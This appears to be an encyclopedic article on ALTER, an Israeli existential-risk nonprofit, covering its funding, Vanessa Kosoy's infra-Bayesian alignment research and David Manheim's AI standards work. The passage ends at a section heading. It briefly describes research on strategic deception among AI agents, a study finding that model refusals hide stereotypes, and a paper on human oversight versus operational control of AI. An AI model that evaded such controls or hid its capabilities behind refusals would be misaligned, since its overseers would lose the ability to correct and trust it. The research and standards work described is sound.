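# ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit on existential risk, and its progress updates

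## What ALTER is, how it has been funded and how it reports

The Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) is a small Israeli nonprofit that works on existential risk, the risk of events that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Its director, David Manheim, a researcher on biological risk and policy, began setting it up in 2021 and announced its launch in June 2022. ALTER has supported mathematical research on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend), worked on AI policy and technical standards, and pressed the Israeli government on biosecurity and public health, including a campaign to put iodine in table salt.

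ALTER is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. In ALTER's mid-2022 update, Manheim described its aim as building an academic and policy focus in Israel on preventing catastrophic and existential risks. He wanted Israeli academics and graduate students to take up AI safety research, and planned to attract them with a conference, grants and introductions to researchers abroad. He registered ALTER as an *amutah*, the usual legal form for an Israeli nonprofit, and complained about the "byzantine mess of regulations" it faced between registering and being able to operate. He arranged to share office space with EA Israel, the national effective altruism group.

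The staff has stayed small. Manheim planned to work full time as director of research and policy from 2023, with an operations manager and a few fellows on limited terms. Ram Rachum studied how multiple AI agents cooperate. Rona Tobolsky worked on biosecurity and iodine policy. Asher Brass worked on AI standards, splitting his time between ALTER and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In 2024 the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, whose alignment research ALTER had supported from the start, joined the staff as a researcher.

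ALTER's end-2023 update lists eight board members: Kosoy, Joshua Fox, Edo Arad, Gidi Kadosh, Daniel Aronovich, Ezra Hausdorff and two new arrivals, Yonatan Cale and Shahar Avin. Kosoy sat on the board while ALTER was raising money for her research programme. None of the updates explains how the board handled that overlap.

### The half-yearly updates

Most of what outsiders can learn about ALTER comes from Manheim himself. Between June 2022 and mid-2026 he posted nine short, informal progress reports on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, about six months apart. As of early December 2026, the mid-2026 update was the latest. A typical report, *ALTER Israel* (Davidmanheim, 2024; the name is his forum username), covers AI standards, mathematical research, biorisk, salt and money in well under a thousand words.

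Readers have done little to scrutinize these updates in public. The end-2022 update received no comments, and the mid-2023 update received one line of thanks for being short and readable. The only response to the three updates from mid-2024 to mid-2025 was an automatic summary posted by the forum's team.

Manheim reports setbacks fairly openly, though less systematically than he once did. ALTER's end-2022 update has a list headed "Challenges", all of it about money and banking. The mid-2023 update lists four "Challenges and Missteps": a disappointing first research hire, the difficulty of telling whether machine-learning research helps safety more than it speeds up AI capabilities, the banking trouble, and a stalled salt campaign. Only the hire is plainly ALTER's own mistake, but on the second entry Manheim also conceded that his ability to screen research was limited and that he relied on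 informal advice from other organisations. Later updates have no such list. They still mention bad news in various places, most of it about things outside ALTER's control, such as the war, slow ministries and a shortage of funds.

Only the end-2023 update gives any sums of money, and none of the updates gives an annual budget. The funders' pages provide some of the missing information but conflict with Manheim's account in places.

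### Start-up grants and the FTX collapse

ALTER's first funding was a $5,000 grant from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which limited it to the cost of setting up the organisation, such as legal fees and accounting (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021, *May-August 2021*). The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's long-run prospects, then granted $70,000 to cover six months of Manheim's salary while he continued his research and set up ALTER.

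That second grant was a judgement on Manheim as a known researcher, and the reasons for it reveal little about ALTER's plans. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues explain in *December 2021* that Manheim had intended to work with the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford, which wanted him but could not pay him, so the fund covered his salary at ALTER instead. Oliver Habryka, who handled the application, wrote that he had not evaluated it in great depth because FHI would have been happy to pay for Manheim's time.

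Two much bigger awards came in the first half of 2022. The FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave ALTER a grant to cover most of its operations, policy work and conferences for 18 months, and a separate one to hire a researcher for Kosoy's programme. *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience*, the Effective Altruism Forum's reference page on ALTER, gives the Future Fund's contribution as $320,000 but doesn't make clear whether this includes the researcher's grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), through which the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn makes most of his grants, recommended a further $400,000 for general support, the eighth-largest sum of the round (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2022). Manheim meant to spend some of the SFF money on more conferences and hold the rest in reserve, and expected it to last through 2024.

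FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 amid allegations that it had defrauded its customers. ALTER stopped spending the grant and moved what remained into a separate account, in case it had to return the money to those customers. The more immediate problem was that ALTER's bank, because of the FTX money, barred it from receiving funds from international organisations, including grants unrelated to FTX. By early 2023 Manheim had not managed to bring in the other money he had been promised (presumably including the SFF grant), and was considering a loan from EA Israel. Even if all the promised money arrived, ALTER could now operate only until the end of 2023, a year less than before.

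By mid-2023 he described the banking trouble as largely resolved. Around the end of that year, ALTER settled with the FTX debtors, the body recovering assets for the exchange's creditors, and returned all the FTX money it had not used. The settlement excluded roughly a third of the initial grant, which ALTER had spent or committed before the bankruptcy. If the initial grant was the full $320,000, ALTER returned a little over $200,000 and did not have to return the other $100,000 or so.

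The Effective Altruism Forum's reference page gives ALTER's funding totals "as of July 2022", but they include awards from the second half of 2023. The page's edit history shows that an editor added the later grants without updating the date. The page also credits ALTER with over $150,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, the umbrella for the two funds that paid its start-up costs. More than half of that is an $80,000 grant to Manheim personally, which the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) describes as funding for research on the structure of risks from AI. The start-up funding was $75,000.

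### The 2023 award and the 2024 rejection

ALTER's next large award was $339,900, which Manheim and the funder describe differently. Manheim says it was two overlapping grants. Lightspeed Grants, a fast-moving programme that also drew mainly on Tallinn's money, gave $316,900 specifically for mathematical alignment research, and SFF added $23,000 that ALTER could use more freely. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists the whole amount under Lightspeed, in instalments of $316,900 and $23,000, with nothing from SFF. It gives the purpose as general support.

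The award's purpose is in doubt, though its total is not. The purpose determines whether ALTER could use the money to pay its director and run its policy work. Manheim had dealt with the grantmakers directly and acted as though the award was restricted, discussing whether to pass part of it to a separate American project. "General support" may just be a default label in SFF's table.

The restriction would also explain an inconsistency between two updates. In the end-2023 update, Manheim wrote that ALTER would have enough cash for core operations until the end of 2024, but warned that the allocation of funds was unclear. In May 2024 he wrote that the core work had not been fully funded for that year, adding "as noted last time". ALTER evidently had money that it could not spend on its own operations.

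He then applied to the 2024 main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and received only a small "speculation grant", a quick award that SFF makes before the main decisions. The *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) supports this, as ALTER is not among the published recommendations, although the round distributed $19.86 million, well above the $5–15 million SFF had forecast.

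According to ALTER's end-2024 update, the feedback was that the round was oversubscribed. One grantmaker said that Israel was not a priority country, and another said that organisations with several priorities were harder to evaluate. Manheim answered that the first comment was based on a misunderstanding, since ALTER's policy work was almost exclusively international and only its talent development was mainly domestic. That is a fair description of its AI standards work, but it fits less well with other work he reports in the same update, including a salt bill in the Israeli parliament, attendance at parliamentary committee meetings on AI, and efforts to bring Israel into the Biological Weapons Convention. He replied to the second comment only that it "seems unfortunate". But the grantmaker had a point, because a funder who cared about AI standards would also have had to form a view on iodine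 and pathogen surveillance, or else restrict the grant.

SFF's method makes this a particular handicap. Each of its evaluators, called recommenders, states how much value they see in every additional dollar to each applicant, and an algorithm then lets them take turns allocating money. SFF designed the process to favour projects that excite at least one recommender over projects that all of them find acceptable, and an organisation that does a bit of everything can easily fail to excite any of them.

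### Contract income, and the grants of 2025 and 2026

By then ALTER also had income from contracts. In 2024 Manheim began consulting for RAND, the American policy research organisation, on biological risks and their overlap with AI, as part of his job at ALTER. The second contract came from ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research, and was with Ashgro, an American charity that holds money and employs staff for projects without a legal entity of their own. ALTER was a subcontractor, employing Kosoy and charging for a little of Manheim's time.

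A grantmaker can insist that its money be spent only on a stated purpose, but once ALTER has delivered contract work, it can spend the fee and overhead as it likes. ALTER hired a political lobbyist for the salt campaign. The cost was small, but grant restrictions made it hard to cover, so Manheim paid it from contract income. He wrote that this flexibility was part of the reason for seeking contract work at all. In ALTER's mid-2025 update, he went further and stated that nonprofit grants cannot fund lobbying.

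The director had to sell his own time to earn this flexibility, and he could not publicly disclose the details of the projects he was planning with RAND. ALTER's income was also insecure, because around the start of 2025 contracts made up almost all of what it expected to earn that year, and Manheim did not know whether they would run past October.

ALTER received grant support again in mid-2025, when Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism, and two speculation grantors from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) funded it for the coming year on condition that it spend the money on AI policy. ALTER could continue its other projects only because it still had the contract income. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $82,000 for ALTER, again labelled general support. Of this, $60,000 was a speculation grant and $22,000 was a matching pledge,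 which SFF pays only as other donors contribute. The recommendation came entirely from one of SFF's three panels.

*Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) simulation of what its recommenders would have done with a bigger budget. ALTER would have received another $10,000 if SFF had distributed an extra $5 million, and another $260,000 if it had distributed an extra $15 million. Some recommenders evidently thought ALTER worth a much larger sum, but only after funding many other organisations.

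Excluding the conditional $22,000, the SFF and Lightspeed awards in these tables total about $800,000, and Tallinn is the named source of all of it. SFF introduced matching pledges partly to reduce this kind of dependence on a single source. The tables omit Open Philanthropy's contribution and the contract fees, so Tallinn's share of ALTER's total income is smaller than it appears there.

ALTER's end-2025 update says that basic work was funded through most of 2026 and asks for donations to unlock the match. The mid-2026 update gives a much better outlook, although the RAND work had ended. New grants, mainly from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and from SFF speculation grants with matching terms, were to cover the base budget to the end of 2028. Manheim had not yet finalised them, and he was looking for more money to expand the staff. The table shows how long he expected ALTER's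 money to last at each point.

| Update | Posted | Stated runway |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2022 | 12 June 2022 | Through 2024, possibly longer |
| End-2022 | Early 2023 | End of 2023, once promised grants arrive |
| Mid-2023 | By July 2023 | None given; fundraising to continue current work |
| End-2023 | Around the turn of 2024 | Core operations to the end of 2024 |
| Mid-2024 | 27 May 2024 | None given; RAND contract "greatly improved" the position |
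| End-2024 | Around the turn of 2025 | "Minimal"; budget mostly met through September 2025 |
| Mid-2025 | July 2025 | AI policy work for the coming year |
| End-2025 | December 2025 | Basic work through most of 2026 |
| Mid-2026 | About July 2026 | Tentatively to the end of 2028 |

By the latest estimate, ALTER has about two and a half years of funding left, the same as in June 2022. The June 2022 estimate also depended partly on a grant that Manheim called tentative, and within about eight months he had cut that estimate by a year.

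## Support for Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Kosoy calls her research programme the learning-theoretic agenda. Over four years, ALTER supported it with a researcher's salary, a prize, a sister project in the United States and a good deal of administration. The research group that grew out of it is now separate from ALTER.

### What the agenda tries to prove

Kosoy wants a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, meaning systems that build models of the world and use them to plan towards goals. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, compares its role to that of theory in cryptography. Cryptographers can prove that a protocol is secure under certain assumptions, and a theory of agents would similarly let researchers prove that a particular AI design pursues its user's goals under stated assumptions. An alignment proof could still fail if engineers built a system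 that broke its assumptions, just as a provably secure protocol doesn't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password. But people could check a list of assumptions instead of a chain of informal arguments, where a mistake might be anywhere.

Kosoy starts from AIXI, an idealised agent described by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It considers every computable world, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, and Kosoy lists several other defects. For example, its reward depends only on what it observes directly, so it could not have the goal of reducing the number of people with malaria.

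Most of the papers that came out of ALTER's support deal with a defect that AIXI shares with ordinary learning theory. The usual theorem states that a learner will end up acting almost as well as if it had known the truth from the start, provided that the true world is among the models it considers, an assumption called realizability. This is reasonable for a board game, but an agent in the physical world can work only with models simple enough for it to compute, and the world is far more complex than the agent. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to Kosoy's alternative, points out that "no-free-lunch" theorems also prevent the agent from simply considering every possibility. The problem is worse when the world contains other agents, because if Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob predicts Alice by simulating her, neither ever finishes.

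### Planning for the worst case

Kosoy's alternative is infra-Bayesianism, in which a model may leave part of the world unspecified. For example, a household robot could have exact probabilities for how a cup moves when pushed, but only a range of possibilities for what the people in the room will do.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) defines an imprecise belief as a nonempty, closed, convex set of probability distributions. A convex set contains every mixture of its members, and a closed set includes its boundary. An action's value is its lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set. The agent picks the action with the highest value, which is called the maximin value.

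Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between two slot-machine arms, each of which pays either 1 or nothing. Arm A pays with a probability known only to lie between 0.4 and 0.9, and arm B pays with probability 0.5. The worst-case average payoff is 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B, so the rule picks B. A learner who considered every probability in A's range equally likely would expect A to pay 0.65 on average and would choose A.

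Regret is the shortfall from the maximin value in the worst environment that the model allows. Over 1,000 rounds the benchmark is 500. A learner that always plays A might collect only 400, so its regret is 100. A learner that always plays B expects 500 and has no regret, even if A would have yielded 0.9 every round, for a total of 900. The more common measure, which compares the learner with the best action in hindsight, would give this second learner a regret of 400. Appel and Kosoy reject that measure because in some problems of this kind it grows exponentially with the length of an episode, whatever the learner does. They also let the environment change within the allowed range from one round to the next, even in response to the learner's earlier choices, so a good run on A guarantees nothing about the next pull.

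The learner can be less timid than this if it also considers a second model, in which A pays with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9. If A's probability never drops below 0.7, both models are true, and the second guarantees 700 over 1,000 rounds. Always playing B now leaves a regret of 200. Appel and Kosoy note that an algorithm with low regret on every model must, on average, roughly match or beat the best guarantee that any true model offers. The agent is therefore pessimistic only about what none of its models determines.

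### The first hire and the prize

ALTER began by hiring a researcher to work on the agenda, a post for which FTX had made a separate grant. In its mid-2023 update, ALTER called this hire "not as successful as hoped" but didn't explain what went wrong. The lessons it drew give some indication: Kosoy would spend more time guiding future recruits, and ALTER would hire people only once it understood their concrete plans. Manheim also wanted a research manager. He called the position critical but had no money for it and expected a suitable candidate to be hard to find.

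In September 2022 ALTER had also announced a $50,000 prize for the best substantial contribution to the agenda submitted before October 2023. This prize was separate from the later one for AI safety research done in Israel. Kosoy, who ran it, wrote that her main reason for doing so was to find people to hire. An entry had to contain either a new theorem that was difficult to prove or an unexpected new definition with "an array of natural properties". ALTER named Adam Shimi, Alexander Appel, Daniel Filan and Kosoy as judges. Each could give up to 4 points, and an entry needed 12 of the possible 16 to win.

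According to a reply under the announcement, apparently from the organisers, there was only one entry, and the judges decided it did not merit the prize.

The prize announcement promised contestants no mentoring and presented this as a good way to identify people who could work with minimal guidance, which was nearly the opposite of the lesson from the first hire. After a little over a year, the prize had turned up nobody. Kosoy argued in 2023 that the agenda had plenty of problems that many researchers could attack in parallel. That may well be right, but an outsider would first have had to learn a large body of unfamiliar mathematics, mostly alone, for an uncertain chance at the money. One reader commented that they were "far from good enough" to contribute.

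### ALTER-US and the separation into CORAL

After the FTX collapse, ALTER was promised replacement money from a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and the winner decides where all of it goes. A new American project under the fiscal sponsor Ashgro took over this funding in late 2023. Its donation page calls it the *ALTER (Affiliate Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project*, and Manheim refers to it as ALTER-US. ALTER's end-2023 update describes it as independent and intended for work outside Israel. ALTER considered passing part of the Lightspeed award to this project.

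ALTER-US hired Gergely Szucs in 2023 and Alexander Appel in the first half of 2024. Appel had already been working on the agenda. He had judged the prize, and its announcement had directed contestants to him and Kosoy with technical questions. Of ALTER's attempts to staff the agenda up to that point, hiring Appel was the only one that led to a major paper.

Kosoy also supervised scholars at MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring alignment researchers with mentors. Hanna Gabor wrote about "infra-Bayesian haggling", an approach to how several agents might jointly reach an outcome. Kosoy later called it the most promising direction for multi-agent problems. Ali Cataltepe worked on string machines, a way of accounting for how long computations take. Szucs, meanwhile, published an article that used infra-Bayesianism to interpret quantum mechanics.

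Manheim mentions all three pieces of work in his mid-2024 update, yet in its opening summary he reports "promising directions but no additional concrete outputs". He presumably meant finished academic papers, in which case ALTER had no new ones to report two years after its launch.

Funding improved with the ARIA contract, which paid for Kosoy's work on the agency's Safeguarded AI programme. Ashgro held the contract, with ALTER as its subcontractor. According to ALTER's end-2024 update, Kosoy was the principal investigator and managed the American team while ALTER employed her. This structure was awkward for a group of three researchers, and by mid-2025 the group had become a separate organisation, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL).

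The new group was still short of money and people. In February 2025 Kosoy proposed a summer mentorship programme for two to four mathematicians or computer scientists (Kosoy (2025), in *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*), then cancelled it for lack of funding. ALTER's mid-2025 update reports that Szucs had left to pursue interests outside both mathematics and alignment, leaving only Kosoy and Appel. Kosoy asked on Manifund, a website where projects seek funding publicly, for money to hire a third researcher for about a year, but raised nothing.

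That request (Kosoy, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*) gives the only public figure for the work's cost, about $400,000 over the previous year. The money came from ARIA, the donor lottery, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which once specialised in mathematical alignment research. Some of it went to Kosoy personally.

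By mid-2026 the group's funding was more secure. ALTER's latest update says that the British government and Open Philanthropy will fund CORAL until about the end of 2027. ALTER still pays Kosoy's salary from this funding and does some of the administration. CORAL also seems to have found its third researcher. Vinayak Pathak, who had asked a question under the mentorship proposal, listed CORAL as his affiliation on a paper with Kosoy in October 2026. The cancelled mentorship programme may therefore have helped CORAL recruit him.

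### The papers

The academic papers began to appear in 2025. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* accepted one based on Kosoy's master's thesis, about a version of the slot-machine problem that can have infinitely many arms and in which the rules linking arms to outcomes are linear. She proved that regret, the learner's total shortfall against its benchmark, grows in proportion to √T, where T is the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. For Kosoy, the result mattered mainly because it increased confidence that infra-Bayesianism is a viable approach.

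Appel and Kosoy then extended this kind of result to a much broader range of problems in a paper at the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), a leading venue in the field. Their algorithm keeps an estimate of what each action does. In every round it considers the models consistent with this estimate and chooses actions that either earn close to what those models guarantee or help distinguish between them. How well any algorithm can do depends on how often these two aims conflict, which the paper measures with a number. The resulting upper and lower bounds on regret don't quite match, but they are close enough to determine for which classes of models regret can grow as T raised to some power below 1.

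One application is reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards over a sequence of steps. The best earlier bound for the robust version of this problem grew as T^(2/3), where T is now the number of episodes. Appel and Kosoy reduced it to √T. With 100 times as many episodes, the new bound grows by a factor of 10, compared with about 21.5 for the old one.

For large problems, the new bound improves on the old one only after many episodes. With S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, the new bound is of order H√(S³AT) and the old one is of order H²(SAT²)^(1/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller only when T exceeds S⁷A/H⁶. This threshold is 20 episodes for a problem with 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, but a billion for one with 100 states, 10 actions and 10 steps.

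The algorithm is also not computationally efficient. The theorem limits how many episodes the learner needs, but the calculations between episodes could take impossibly long. Appel and Kosoy left open whether any fast algorithm achieves √T here. One exists if the learner can see each choice the environment makes, but they consider this assumption unnatural for their purposes.

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies a simpler problem without probabilities, in which a learner predicts a set of possible labels instead of one. The prediction is correct if it includes the label that occurs and contains nothing that the true rule forbids. In a Python file, for example, "2=" can be followed only by another "=", but many symbols can follow "2==". Kosoy proved that over N predictions, the number of mistakes either stays below a fixed limit, grows roughly as √N, or grows in proportion to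 N, depending on the class of rules. The COLT 2026 *Conference Program* includes the paper.

In October, *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) made progress on the efficiency question for a special case, with a fast algorithm for the linear slot-machine problem when the arms and the outcomes each form a ball. The first version of the algorithm plays one arm for a block of n rounds and compares the average outcome with a running estimate of what that arm can produce. If the average falls outside the estimate, the algorithm widens the estimate. This happens only about log n times, so these blocks add roughly n log n to the regret. Each of the roughly T/n remaining blocks adds about √n, for a total of about T/√n. Choosing n = T^(2/3) balances the two terms and gives regret of about T^(2/3).

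The final version reaches √T by ending a block as soon as the outcomes clearly disagree with the estimate. Apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can do better. Kosoy and Pathak proved the first bound mostly by themselves, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the improvement when they gave it their notes.

They also showed that the problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex (the shape made by all probabilities over a finite list of results) instead of a ball, or if the arms form a general polytope, a shape with flat sides. NP-hard means that no fast algorithm exists unless P equals NP. With a short list of arms, as in the example of A and B above, older methods already solve the problem efficiently. Whether the 2025 reinforcement learning problem can be solved efficiently remains open, and Kosoy and Pathak list this question as future work.

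There is some sign that other learning theorists have noticed the work. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) cites *Ambiguous Online Learning* in one clause of its review of related research. The paper works out which classes of rules a learner can learn when a question has several right answers, as with a theorem that has many valid proofs. One of its main results is that seeing a single right answer per question can be much less useful than seeing all of them. The results concern the number of examples a learner needs, not computing time, so they don't bear on the efficiency question. They also don't build on Kosoy's theorems, since the learner in this paper gives one answer at a time and sees questions drawn from a fixed distribution.

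### How far this is from real AI systems

In the mentorship proposal, Kosoy called the agenda "our last best chance for solving the technical alignment problem". She argued that regulation could only gain time, and that the agenda was the way to use it. In 2023 she had been fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution, but much less sure that it would do so in time, and she acknowledged that most of the work remained.

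Under Kosoy's plan, researchers would first solve the basic problems of the theory, then turn her proposed alignment method, Physicalist Superimitation, from an informal sketch into a mathematical model. The method would have an AI work out which processes in the universe are agents, identify its user among them, infer what the user values, and act on it. Early models would make completely unrealistic assumptions. Even the "semi-realistic" stage would only require a design that people could build in some utopian scenario, such as a halt to all other AI development and a century to work in. Engineering a real system would come only after that. The papers from 2025 and 2026 belong to the first step, and the only fast algorithm among their results is for a problem much simpler than anything a commercial AI agent faces.

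One reviewer of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* liked the agenda's elegance but doubted that it was a good way to reduce risk. They thought that safety research based on AIXI was overrated compared with agendas that rely on automating research. Another reviewer thought Kosoy's agenda was underrated because, if large numbers of AIs will be doing research, someone has to decide what they should work on, and Kosoy's problems are good candidates.

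Kosoy had already addressed the more general worry about real systems in the overview. She wrote that experiments alone cannot show whether a result will carry over to larger systems or new designs, so some theory is necessary. The theory doesn't have to describe a real system exactly. An engineer who understands heat and entropy reasons better about engines even without calculating anything, and a real AI might follow the formal model only loosely, provided that its builders could argue convincingly that the differences don't matter. This is a good argument for having a theory of agents, but a weaker one for expecting hers to be ready when it is needed, and she doesn't claim to know that it will be.

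The October 2026 paper gives the second reviewer some support. Around the end of 2024, Kosoy still described the shortage of competent researchers as the agenda's bottleneck, and much of what ALTER tried was meant to relieve that shortage. Less than two years later, a general-purpose AI model used the group's own notes to improve one of CORAL's main results, although Kosoy and Pathak had already chosen, formulated and partly solved the problem.

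## AI policy, standards and the Israeli AI safety community

While Kosoy worked on theory, Manheim tried to interest other Israeli researchers in AI safety. He began with a conference, AISIC 2022, at the Technion, a technological university in Haifa. The Technion's *AI Safety Israel Conference* website lists him and Erez Firt, who directs a centre for the humanities and AI, as the organisers. The speakers included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. In ALTER's mid-2023 update, Manheim wrote that the conference had raised the profile of AI safety in Israel and helped to identify possible researchers. The clearest result he reported was one recruit, and he gave no attendance figures.

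That recruit was Ram Rachum, ALTER's first AI safety fellow. He studied strategic deception and games among several AI agents, working with Israeli academics and researchers at DeepMind, and helped run a London conference on rebellion and disobedience in AI. By the end of 2023 he had written several papers on how agents cooperate, and AAMAS, a leading conference on multi-agent systems, had accepted the latest for 2024. His fellowship had ended by then and, according to ALTER's end-2023 update, he was looking for funding to continue as an affiliate.

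Rachum's subject shows why Manheim had trouble screening machine-learning research. A study of how AI agents deceive or cooperate could help people foresee dangerous behaviour, but it could also help developers build more effective agents. Manheim tried to match fellows with mentors who were better able to oversee the work, and called the problem a bottleneck for promoting such research.

ALTER also helped start an introductory course on AI safety, hosted a question-and-answer session for 20 people with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, and ran weekly coworking sessions with EA Israel. By the end of 2023 there was also a reading group, and at least one member had won outside funding. The war then halted the reading group and the coworking. A year later people were discussing whether to restart the coworking, and Manheim blamed the slow progress on the war and a lack of money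 to support researchers directly.

In 2025 ALTER and the Israeli Association for Artificial Intelligence (IAAI) set up an annual prize for AI safety research done in Israel. Reuth Mirsky, Sarah Keren and Scott Aaronson agreed to do the final review of papers. IAAI lists a winner for 2025 and is taking nominations for the second prize until 30 December 2026.

Two Technion graduate students, Rom Himelstein and Amit Levi, received an honourable mention (Technion, *Congratulations to Rom Himelstein and Amit Levi*, 2026). Many tests for bias in language models offer "cannot be determined" as an answer and count a model as fair if it chooses that option. Himelstein and Levi prompted models to answer anyway and found substantial stereotypes that the refusals had hidden. Bias is only distantly related to existential risk, but the same flaw would matter in tests for dangerous capabilities, where a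 refusal can also hide what a model can do.

### From the Knesset to standards bodies

At first ALTER also hoped to influence AI policy in Israel. Manheim was in touch with the government about AI regulation by early 2023, and in 2024 he attended meetings of the science and technology committee of the Knesset, the Israeli parliament. He met some of the main people involved, but concluded in ALTER's end-2024 update that Israeli regulation was "unlikely to be directly impactful". He gave no reason, but a likely one is that the developers of the most capable models are mainly subject to American and European rules.

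By then he described AI policy and standards as ALTER's primary focus, and grants restricted to AI policy reinforced that choice in 2025. He argues for work on standards because they define the terms that governments, companies and courts later use to judge whether an organisation has behaved properly. Few people want to attend standards meetings, so a small nonprofit may have more influence there than in a parliament.

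In the first half of 2024, ALTER joined a consortium of outside organisations that advises NIST, the US standards institute, on AI safety. According to David Manheim's mid-2024 update, ALTER took on Asher Brass to work on NIST and cybersecurity, and helped host a private event on how organisations can contribute to safety standards. Manheim's own work in the consortium dealt mainly with biological risks from AI models and with what developers should report about their systems. He hoped to inform companies and build norms for testing, and did not expect NIST to impose anything.

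Outsiders can't judge how well this went because the consortium's members are allowed to share most of its work only with one another. By mid-2025, the change of US president had slowed the consortium and left its status uncertain.

Manheim also took part as an individual expert in drafting the EU's code of practice, which guides companies on complying with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. He pressed for external auditors and evaluations. He praised the people chairing the process but thought some of the risks the draft covered were not worth the cost of regulating, particularly for less advanced models.

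### How a voluntary standard acquires legal force

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cannot make anyone follow its standards, but they can acquire legal force in stages. First, a law states a general duty, as the EU's AI Act does in requiring human oversight of high-risk AI systems. A standards committee then specifies for engineers what counts as adequate oversight. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from the German engineering association VDE, describes a forthcoming European standard that will translate the Act's duties into engineering and governance measures.

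After that, other people start to rely on the text. In ALTER's mid-2025 update, Manheim explained that under many legal rules, organisations are expected to follow "best practice", and that a standard sets the minimum for this. A company that ignored the standard would have to explain why its own approach was good enough. Customers also write standards into contracts, and regulators often adopt them later, as Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) note in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*.

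Once the European Commission has formally recognised a European standard under the AI Act, regulators must presume that a system built to it meets the requirements it covers. Manheim cited a technical report from the Commission's research service for the expectation that ISO standards will settle the meaning of terms such as "human oversight". But the European standards bodies are also writing their own text on the subject, CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, and the British standards body published a draft in July 2026 (BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026)). The ISO text could influence the European one or count as evidence of good practice elsewhere, but the European text is the most direct route into EU law, and Manheim does not report working on it.

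Manheim's main ISO project is ISO/IEC 42105, a guide to human oversight of AI systems. Work on it began in August 2023, according to *Information technology* (2025), a project page from the German standards body DIN. Manheim joined as one of the guide's authors the following year. ISO/IEC opened a ballot on the committee draft in December 2024, and the fuller draft went to national standards bodies in November 2025. Manheim hoped to use that round to clarify the requirements with small wording changes. He noted that any technical changes could mean an extra vote on a final draft.

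By mid-2026 the standard had reached this final-draft stage, at which national bodies can approve or reject the text but no longer rewrite it. So the earlier round probably led to technical changes, though Manheim doesn't say whether any were his. The target for publication was late 2026. Manheim wrote in 2024 that the process was very slow, might be "outpaced by the risk itself" and would not lead directly to binding rules.

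He has contributed to two other ISO documents. In one, on the risks of generative AI, he tried to have loss of control and bioterrorism listed explicitly among the risks organisations should consider. In the other, on reliability, he wanted the text to state clearly what reliability tests cannot establish.

### Oversight and control

Manheim wrote *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) with Aidan Homewood of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, to influence the ISO discussions. Manheim and Homewood complain that laws and standards use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. They define control as operational measures, taken before or while a system runs, that prevent failures. Oversight either happens afterwards or belongs to management and policy. It detects failures, repairs the damage, or gives people a reason to avoid the next one. Oversight can prevent a failure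 only if it triggers some form of control.

A car's fuel injector acts too quickly for anyone to supervise, so engineers control it by programming strict limits in advance. This works because they can specify every relevant situation. A self-driving car encounters far more situations, and its designers may rely on a passenger to take over when heavy rain stops the sensors from working. If the operator uses the car to carry children, or parcels with nobody on board, that safeguard is gone even though the software has not changed.

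Manheim and Homewood therefore reject the idea that a "human in the loop" is enough. A person whose job is to approve decisions the machine has effectively already made adds only the appearance of oversight. They want companies to document, for each risk, what the human does, what conditions the method depends on, how it could fail and when someone will review it. Companies must then argue that these measures are sufficient, which they sometimes won't be able to do. For instance, when a language model changes code in a complex system, a person watching in real time often cannot tell what the changes will do, though tests or formal proofs may help.

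Manheim and Homewood's distinction between control and oversight is less sharp than their definitions suggest. A factory inspector who rejects faulty products oversees the production line if the line is treated as a separate system, but is part of its control if the whole factory is treated as one system. They acknowledge that managers have to choose where to draw the boundary. Their demand for documentation is stronger because it applies wherever the boundary is drawn.

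The ISO project has not adopted this vocabulary, at least in its official scope. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) uses "human oversight" as its name for both the control and the monitoring of AI systems by people. That makes control a part of oversight, the usage the paper was meant to correct. The scope had the same wording in December 2024, before the paper appeared, and the body of the standard may still include the paper's more practical points.

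Manheim presented the paper at a workshop on AI governance held at AAAI 2026, a major AI conference. ALTER had explained this six months before its mid-2026 update, which says only that he presented it "at AAAI 2026".

### Standards for evaluations and audits

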